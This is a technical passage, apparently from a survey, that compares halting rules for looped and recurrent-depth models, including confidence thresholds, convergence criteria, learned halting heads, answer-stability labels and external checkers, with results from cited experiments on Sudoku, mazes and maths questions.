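The model stops when $c_t$ or $m_t$ rises above a threshold, or when $H_t$ falls below a threshold. None of these measures has a training target, though developers usually choose the threshold using examples with known answers.

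Margin and entropy can disagree about which prediction is more settled. If a language model gives two words 50% each, the margin is zero and the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one word 50% and fifty others 1% each, the margin is 0.49 and the entropy is 3.8 bits. The second prediction is more settled by margin but less settled by entropy. An answer with many parts can also be wrong even when the model is confident in each part. A Sudoku grid with 50 blanks, each filled with 99% confidence, has only a 61% chance of being entirely correct if the errors are independent.

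In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested a confidence rule on machine translation. Their network can give an answer after any of its six decoder layers, though it isn't an iterative model because the layers have separate weights. They tried 10,000 random sets of thresholds and kept the best on validation data. For English to French, the rule matched a standard six-layer network while using 2.5 layers on average. But measuring confidence requires scoring all 44,000 vocabulary entries after every layer. When they counted this computation, a trained halting head gave a better tradeoff between speed and quality.

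A rule that stops the model when it is confident can stop it too early, because a confident model can be wrong. The rule can also run the model for too long, because the model may remain unsure after further steps have stopped helping. On the maths word problems in *RecurTrace*, a margin rule ran 5.6 loops on average and got 54.1% right, while running two loops on every question got 54.7% right.

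### Convergence

Convergence rules stop the model when another step changes little. Writing $\Delta_t = z_t - z_{t-1}$ for the change in the state, three versions are

$$\|\Delta_t\| < \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) < \epsilon, \qquad \|\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1}\| < \epsilon$$

These signals measure the change in the state, the change in the predicted probabilities, and the difference between successive changes in the state, sometimes called acceleration. They need no labels, except any used to set the threshold $\epsilon$.

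*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) compared three stopping rules on a 12-layer language model that loops three groups of its middle layers. The changes in the state shrank quickly over the first five to ten steps, and each pointed about 50 to 60 degrees away from the one before, so the state moved in a spiral. For the rule based on acceleration, raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of prediction quality. The rule based on predicted probabilities also preserved quality but was slower, because it has to score the whole vocabulary at each step. The rule based on the size of the change was fast, but the model's predictions got worse at thresholds above 0.001.

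A steady spiral does not by itself make the acceleration small, although Pappone and colleagues argue that acceleration falls when the spiral settles into a steady curve. If every change has length $s$ and turns by an angle $\theta$ from the previous one, the acceleration is $2s\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 0.84 to 1.0 times $s$ at the angles they measured. Their rule also requires two small values in a row, which may explain part of its advantage. They tested only one small model.

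### Settling on a wrong answer

A state can stop changing without having reached the solution. Ren and Liu tracked the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's state as it worked on individual Sudokus and found four patterns. In some runs the model solved the puzzle within a few steps, and in others the state kept wandering and the model failed. In the other two patterns, the state stayed near a wrong answer for many steps, then either jumped to the solution or never left.

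A convergence rule would stop the last two kinds of run on a wrong grid. This at least saves computation when the run would never have escaped, but it loses a correct answer when the run would have jumped.

In one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped two competing fixed points, which are states that another step leaves unchanged. The model solved the puzzle in one or two steps when it started nearer the correct fixed point, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed trapped for an unpredictable number of steps, sometimes permanently.

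Since more steps may not free a trapped model, another option is to give it fresh attempts. Running the model on nine copies of each puzzle, each relabelled by consistently swapping the digits, raised accuracy from 54.5% to 73.2%. Combining relabelling with ten saved versions of the model and easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%. The answer was chosen by a vote that counted only attempts in which the halting head signalled a stop within the step limit.

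Huang and colleagues tried to make convergence more informative by changing how the model trains. Their Equilibrium Reasoners start each training run from a random state and add a little noise at every step. The same puzzle then has to lead to the same solution from many starting points. To measure convergence, they use the residual, the distance the state would move in one more step:

$$r_t = \|f(z_t, x) - z_t\|$$

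They also derive when a small residual guarantees a correct answer. Suppose that near a fixed point, each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most a fraction $L < 1$ of what it was. The state is then within $r_t/(1-L)$ of the fixed point. If the fixed point gives the correct answer, with every correct entry scoring at least $\gamma$ above its rivals, and these score gaps change by at most $G$ per unit of distance, the current answer is correct whenever

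$$r_t < \frac{(1-L)\,\gamma}{G}$$

For example, with $L = 0.9$, $\gamma = 2$ and $G = 4$, the residual would have to be below 0.05. The guarantee assumes that the fixed point is correct, which can't be checked from the residual.

In their trained models, lower residuals were associated with lower error. Random starts and noise raised accuracy after 16 steps from 84.8% to 86.4% on Sudoku and from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes with a single shortest path. With 64 steps and 128 random starts per puzzle, the models reached 99.8% on Sudoku and 93.0% on the mazes. For Sudoku, choosing the attempt with the smallest residual worked at least as well as a majority vote. With an ordinary Tiny Recursive Model, this method could do worse than voting because some attempts had converged on wrong answers.

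Training can therefore make convergence a good guide. But choosing the most settled of 128 attempts is easier than deciding from one attempt whether to stop. Huang and colleagues used a learned head instead of the residual to stop individual runs early.

### Labels made from the correct answer

A halting head needs a training target, and there are several ways to make one from the correct answer $y$. Elbayad and colleagues compared two. For each word, they labelled one layer $d$ as the right exit:

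$$d^*_{\text{correct}} = \arg\max_d\big(\mathbf{1}[a_d = y] - \lambda d\big), \qquad d^*_{\text{likelihood}} = \arg\max_d\big(\log p_d(y) - \lambda d\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small penalty per layer. Suppose the probability of the correct word after layers 1 to 6 is 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.86, and the correct word is the top candidate from layer 2 on. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the correctness label picks layer 2, where the prediction first becomes correct. The likelihood label picks layer 4, the last layer whose gain in likelihood exceeds the penalty.

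Neither label was better in every case. On a small German–English dataset, correctness labels worked better for heads that decided after each layer whether to stop. One of these models came close to the six-layer network's quality while using an average of 1.42 layers. Likelihood labels were better when the head chose one depth for a whole sentence, and slightly better for word-by-word stopping on the much larger English–French dataset.

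Elbayad and colleagues first trained the network with equal loss weights on all six exits, then added the halting head while continuing to train every exit, so these labels did not decide which layers received training.

The recursive puzzle models use a simpler target, the probability that the current answer is correct. Their heads also end runs during training, which is very different from letting the answer key end them. Huang and colleagues compared the two directly, which the earlier experiments did not. They trained a looped network with two internal states on Sudoku-Extreme under three halting rules, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each rule. In every case, they computed a loss and updated the weights after each step.

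| Halting rule in training | Accuracy on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | 75.4% |
| Learned head | 84.8% |
| Oracle halting | 13.6% |

They report that the model trained with oracle halting overfitted, despite the thousand shuffled copies of each training puzzle, and that its average number of steps fell to nearly one. This is direct evidence that oracle halting can cause depth collapse. The accuracy gap is far too large to be chance, since their baseline with a learned head varied by only about 0.6 points between training runs.

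The collapsed model did worse than the simple looped network described at the start, which solved 32.6%. That network had one internal state and a longer gradient path, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that oracle halting did more than leave the later steps unused. It may have made the first step memorise more, or the later steps may have changed correct grids into wrong ones. A forced-exit curve and the shuffled-stopping control would help distinguish these two explanations.

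The difference between 84.8% and 13.6% is surprising, because a well-trained head stops at nearly the same step as a check against the answer key would. One reason may be that the head sometimes continues past a correct grid it doesn't yet classify as correct, which gives the later steps some training. Training the head may also help in itself, since Huang and colleagues found that it reduced overfitting even when the head could not end runs. A random minimum number of steps could matter too, but neither their pseudocode nor Jolicoeur-Martineau's includes one.

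The main drawback of a correctness head at test time is the time spent on puzzles the model will never solve. The next table gives results from Huang and colleagues on 2,048 Sudokus. The last column is an estimate that assumes the head never stops on a puzzle that a full run would not solve.

| Step limit | Accuracy, all steps | Accuracy, head stops | Mean steps with head | Mean steps due to unsolved puzzles |
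|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 90.9% | 90.1% | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| 256 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| 1,024 | 96.1% | 95.3% | 58.7 | 39.9 |

At the highest limit, the model would use about two-thirds of its steps on the 3.9% of puzzles it doesn't solve. The head may correctly classify those grids as wrong, but another step may not fix them.

### "Wrong now" and "will improve"

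A head that continues on wrong answers and a head that continues when more steps will help have different targets:

$$\text{mismatch}_t = \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq y], \qquad \text{improve}_t = \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{t'>t}\ell_{t'} < \ell_t - \delta\Big]$$

The mismatch target is 1 whenever the current answer is wrong. The improvement target, which *RecurTrace* uses, is 1 if the loss at some later step is lower by more than a margin $\delta$.

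The two targets disagree most on questions that the model can't answer at any depth. In the *RecurTrace* experiments on MathQA, a set of maths word problems, the model got 1,087 of 2,400 questions wrong after two loops. It answered only 151 of those correctly at any depth from 1 to 16. A perfect mismatch head would therefore continue on all 1,087, though for 86% of them no later loop, up to the 16th, would give the correct answer.

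The correctness labels from Elbayad and colleagues already avoid this problem. If no layer predicts the correct word, every layer scores zero before the penalty for depth is subtracted, so the first layer becomes the target. Distinguishing a hopeless example from one that needs more computation requires looking at later answers as well as the current one.

Ouro's gate also learns from improvements in the loss, but it uses how much the most recent loop helped. It could therefore stop too early on a long plateau like those of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The improvement target would train the head to continue, provided that the labels cover enough later steps to include the jump that ends the plateau.

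### The RecurTrace experiment

*RecurTrace* starts from a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion weights and repeats three of its 28 layers. A memory gives each repeated layer access to its own outputs from up to three earlier loops. The original weights stay frozen while the added parts train at random depths. The researchers then freeze the added parts too and train a halting head, a single linear layer whose input is the average state over the question.

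To make the labels, they computed the loss at every depth from 1 to 16 for about 5,000 examples. They set the margin $\delta$ to 0.01 and trained the head on labels at depths 1, 2, 4 and 6. They froze everything else, as in Ouro's second stage, so that training the head could not reduce the training of the later loops. In use, the head chooses one depth for each question, and the model uses it for every token of the answer.

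The results below are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 2,400 questions. The two penalty-based heads use the objectives of Adaptive Computation Time and *PonderNet*. The confidence and mismatch heads adapt methods from other work to the same model.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Mean loops |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 loop | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Always 2 loops | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Always 8 loops | 53.6% | 8.00 |
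| Always 16 loops | 47.5% | 16.00 |
| Penalty-based heads | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty-based heads, at least 2 loops | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Top-probability threshold | 53.0% | 4.15 |
| Margin threshold | 54.1% | 5.63 |
| Learned confidence head | 55.3% | 3.21 |
| Mismatch head | 55.7% | 2.12 |
| Improvement head, at least 2 loops | 56.9% | 2.04 |
| Best depth for each question, chosen with the answer | 61.0% | – |

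The improvement head beat the mismatch head by 1.2 percentage points, or about 30 questions, while using slightly fewer loops. It closed about a third of the gap between the best fixed depth and the correctness oracle's 61.0%.

The head achieved this by stopping at the two-loop minimum on 97.3% of questions. The other 65 or so included all 56 corrections mentioned earlier, and only three answers changed from right to wrong. Running randomly chosen wrong answers longer could correct at most 13.9% of them, so the head was very selective. But it was also cautious, correcting only 56 of the 151 wrong answers that some depth would have fixed.

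The minimum of two loops, rather than the improvement target, prevented collapse. Without the minimum, the head at the same threshold averaged 1.06 loops and, in the one training run reported, got 1,197 questions right, compared with 1,199 when every question got a single loop. Lower thresholds made the head run longer, but the best of them reached only 53.6% with 2.80 loops, which was below the result of running two loops on every question. The minimum added 114 correct answers, and the head then added 53.

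The researchers set both the minimum and the threshold on separate questions, so the gain doesn't come from tuning on the test set. The result also shows that a head can seem accurate without making useful stopping decisions. At depth 1, the head ranked a question whose answer would improve above one whose answer wouldn't about 76% of the time, but its decisions at the chosen threshold were no better than stopping on every question.

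A minimum number of loops isn't always necessary. Separate heads trained for five other tasks were allowed to stop after one loop, and all five beat the best fixed depth. On a set of school maths problems, for example, the head got 10.4% right with an average of 1.72 loops, compared with 9.2% for the best fixed depth. On a set of science questions, it got 69.7% with an average of 1.06 loops, compared with 67.9%. Stopping after about one loop on average can therefore be a good policy when few questions benefit from more.

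### Predicting that another step will do harm

The improvement target equals 1 if any later depth has a lower loss, even if all the other later depths are worse, so a value of 1 doesn't mean that the next step is safe. The drop from 54.7% at two loops to 47.5% at 16 shows that overshooting can significantly hurt performance.

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) adapts a language model with 27 billion weights to carry its internal state from one token to the next and to run one to four passes per token. The model has no built-in signal that it has finished, so something else must set the number of passes. Aviss trained a probe, a small predictor that reads the state, to predict at the first generated token whether additional passes would preserve the eventual answer or break it.

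This early signal is useful because the choice of depth affects every token that follows. But labeling only whether an answer changes isn't enough, because some changes are corrections. The labels have to use the correct answer to distinguish harmful changes from improvements.

Aviss obtained the system's highest reported score by using an oracle, rather than the probe, to choose between one and four passes for each question. The model reached 61.11% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which was 15.15 points above a comparable model without the state stream. Because an oracle chose the number of passes, this score is an upper limit, similar to any-step accuracy, and lucky guesses among the four answer options could account for some of the gain.

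### Stability of the model's own answers

A model can also stop when its answer no longer changes. The simplest version waits until several answers in a row agree, which needs no labels but uses extra steps to confirm each answer. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) instead trains a language model to predict that its answer has become stable. This model reasons by writing text rather than looping layers, but the decision to stop is similar.

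They take a complete piece of written reasoning and ask the model for a short answer at up to 40 points along the way. If $a_j$ is the answer at point $j$, and $a_{\text{end}}$ the answer at the end, the label is

$$s_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a_{\text{end}}]$$

The stability label is 1 at a given point only if the answer there and every later answer match the final one. In one example, the correct answer was 107 degrees. The model first gave it after 1,235 tokens, where a rule that stopped at the first correct answer would have stopped. The model then changed to 106 and later returned to 107, so the stability label becomes 1 only at 1,573 tokens.

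The labels compare the model's answers only with each other, so a wrong answer that never changes also counts as a reason to stop. Brown and colleagues consider this desirable, since the remaining text would use tokens without correcting the answer. They still used known answers to choose 50 training problems of medium difficulty and a setting for the method. When they made the labels from the correct answers instead, only 689 of 40,000 labels changed, and the results were similar.

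Training uses these labels to adjust the probability of the token that ends the reasoning, with a penalty that keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. On 500 competition maths problems, a model with 4 billion weights used 39.9% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. These figures include answers that the researchers requested when the model reached its token limit. Without the penalty, the model repeated the ending token or never gave an answer, and its accuracy was close to zero.

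Learning when to stop worked better than imitating shortened reasoning. Brown and colleagues cut the same texts at their first stable answer and trained the model to reproduce the shortened versions. That model was 87.5% accurate, compared with 93.6% for a version of Settle that used almost exactly the same number of tokens.

Settle reached 94.4% accuracy with about 2,900 tokens, while a confidence rule that repeatedly tests trial answers reached 94.8% with 3,153. When the researchers tuned the confidence rule to use fewer tokens, it reached 94.0% with 2,795.

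A stability label has a weakness because it covers only the recorded run. If a puzzle model holds a wrong grid from step 5 to step 16 but would solve the puzzle at step 62, a label based on a 16-step record marks the wrong grid as stable from step 5. This is a concern for looped networks because the Hierarchical Reasoning Model makes sudden jumps and the Tiny Recursive Model reaches some solutions late. Longer records would help, but they take more compute to produce.

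### External checkers

A program that checks an answer against the rules, as described earlier for Sudoku, can also end a run. Ren and Liu define a count of conflicts that could serve in one, taken over all rows, columns and boxes $u$:

$$E(a) = \sum_u \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{count}(d,u) - 1\big)$$

If a row contains three 4s, for example, the 4s add two to the count. A complete grid obeys the rules exactly when $E(a) = 0$. A stopping rule also has to check that the puzzle's given digits are unchanged, because the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can overwrite them and could produce a valid grid for a different puzzle.

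Ren and Liu use the conflict count to analyse the model, not to stop it. Their analysis shows why a checker should wait for zero conflicts instead of stopping once the count no longer falls. Between a wrong fixed point and the solution, the count rose slightly before falling to zero, so a rule that stopped at the lowest count so far would have kept the wrong grid.

A complete checker never stops the model on a wrong answer, but it can't help a trapped model find the right one. Many tasks have no complete checker. Unit tests can miss a fault in a program, and a quick check can confirm that a delivery route visits every city but not that it is the shortest.

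A checker that is safe at test time can still be harmful in training. In Sudoku, a complete checker stops at the same step as oracle halting, so using it to end training runs would produce the same runs as the rule that left the model of Huang and colleagues at 13.6%. Keeping the checker at test time would fix the leak, but the later steps would still get too little training. It is safer to choose the training depth another way and add the checker after training.

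The network itself learns from correct answers in every case below, so the second column refers only to the stopping signal.

| Signal | Correct answer needed in training? | Needed at test? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (top probability, margin, entropy) | No, except to tune the threshold | No | Stops on confident errors, or runs on when the model stays unsure |
| Change in the state | No, except to tune the threshold | No | Stops at wrong fixed points; depends on the scale of the state |
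| Change in the prediction | No, except to tune the threshold | No | Stops on a plateau before a late correction; costly with a large vocabulary |
| Acceleration | No, except to tune the threshold | No | Stops at wrong fixed points; little tested |
| Head predicting correctness | Yes, as a label | No | Spends many steps on examples the model can't solve |
| Head predicting improvement | Yes, to compute the losses at later steps | No | May stop after one step without a minimum; misses many fixable errors |
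| Head predicting a stable answer | No, though it can help choose training problems | No | Treats a persistent wrong answer as finished |
| External checker | No | No | Unavailable or incomplete for many tasks |
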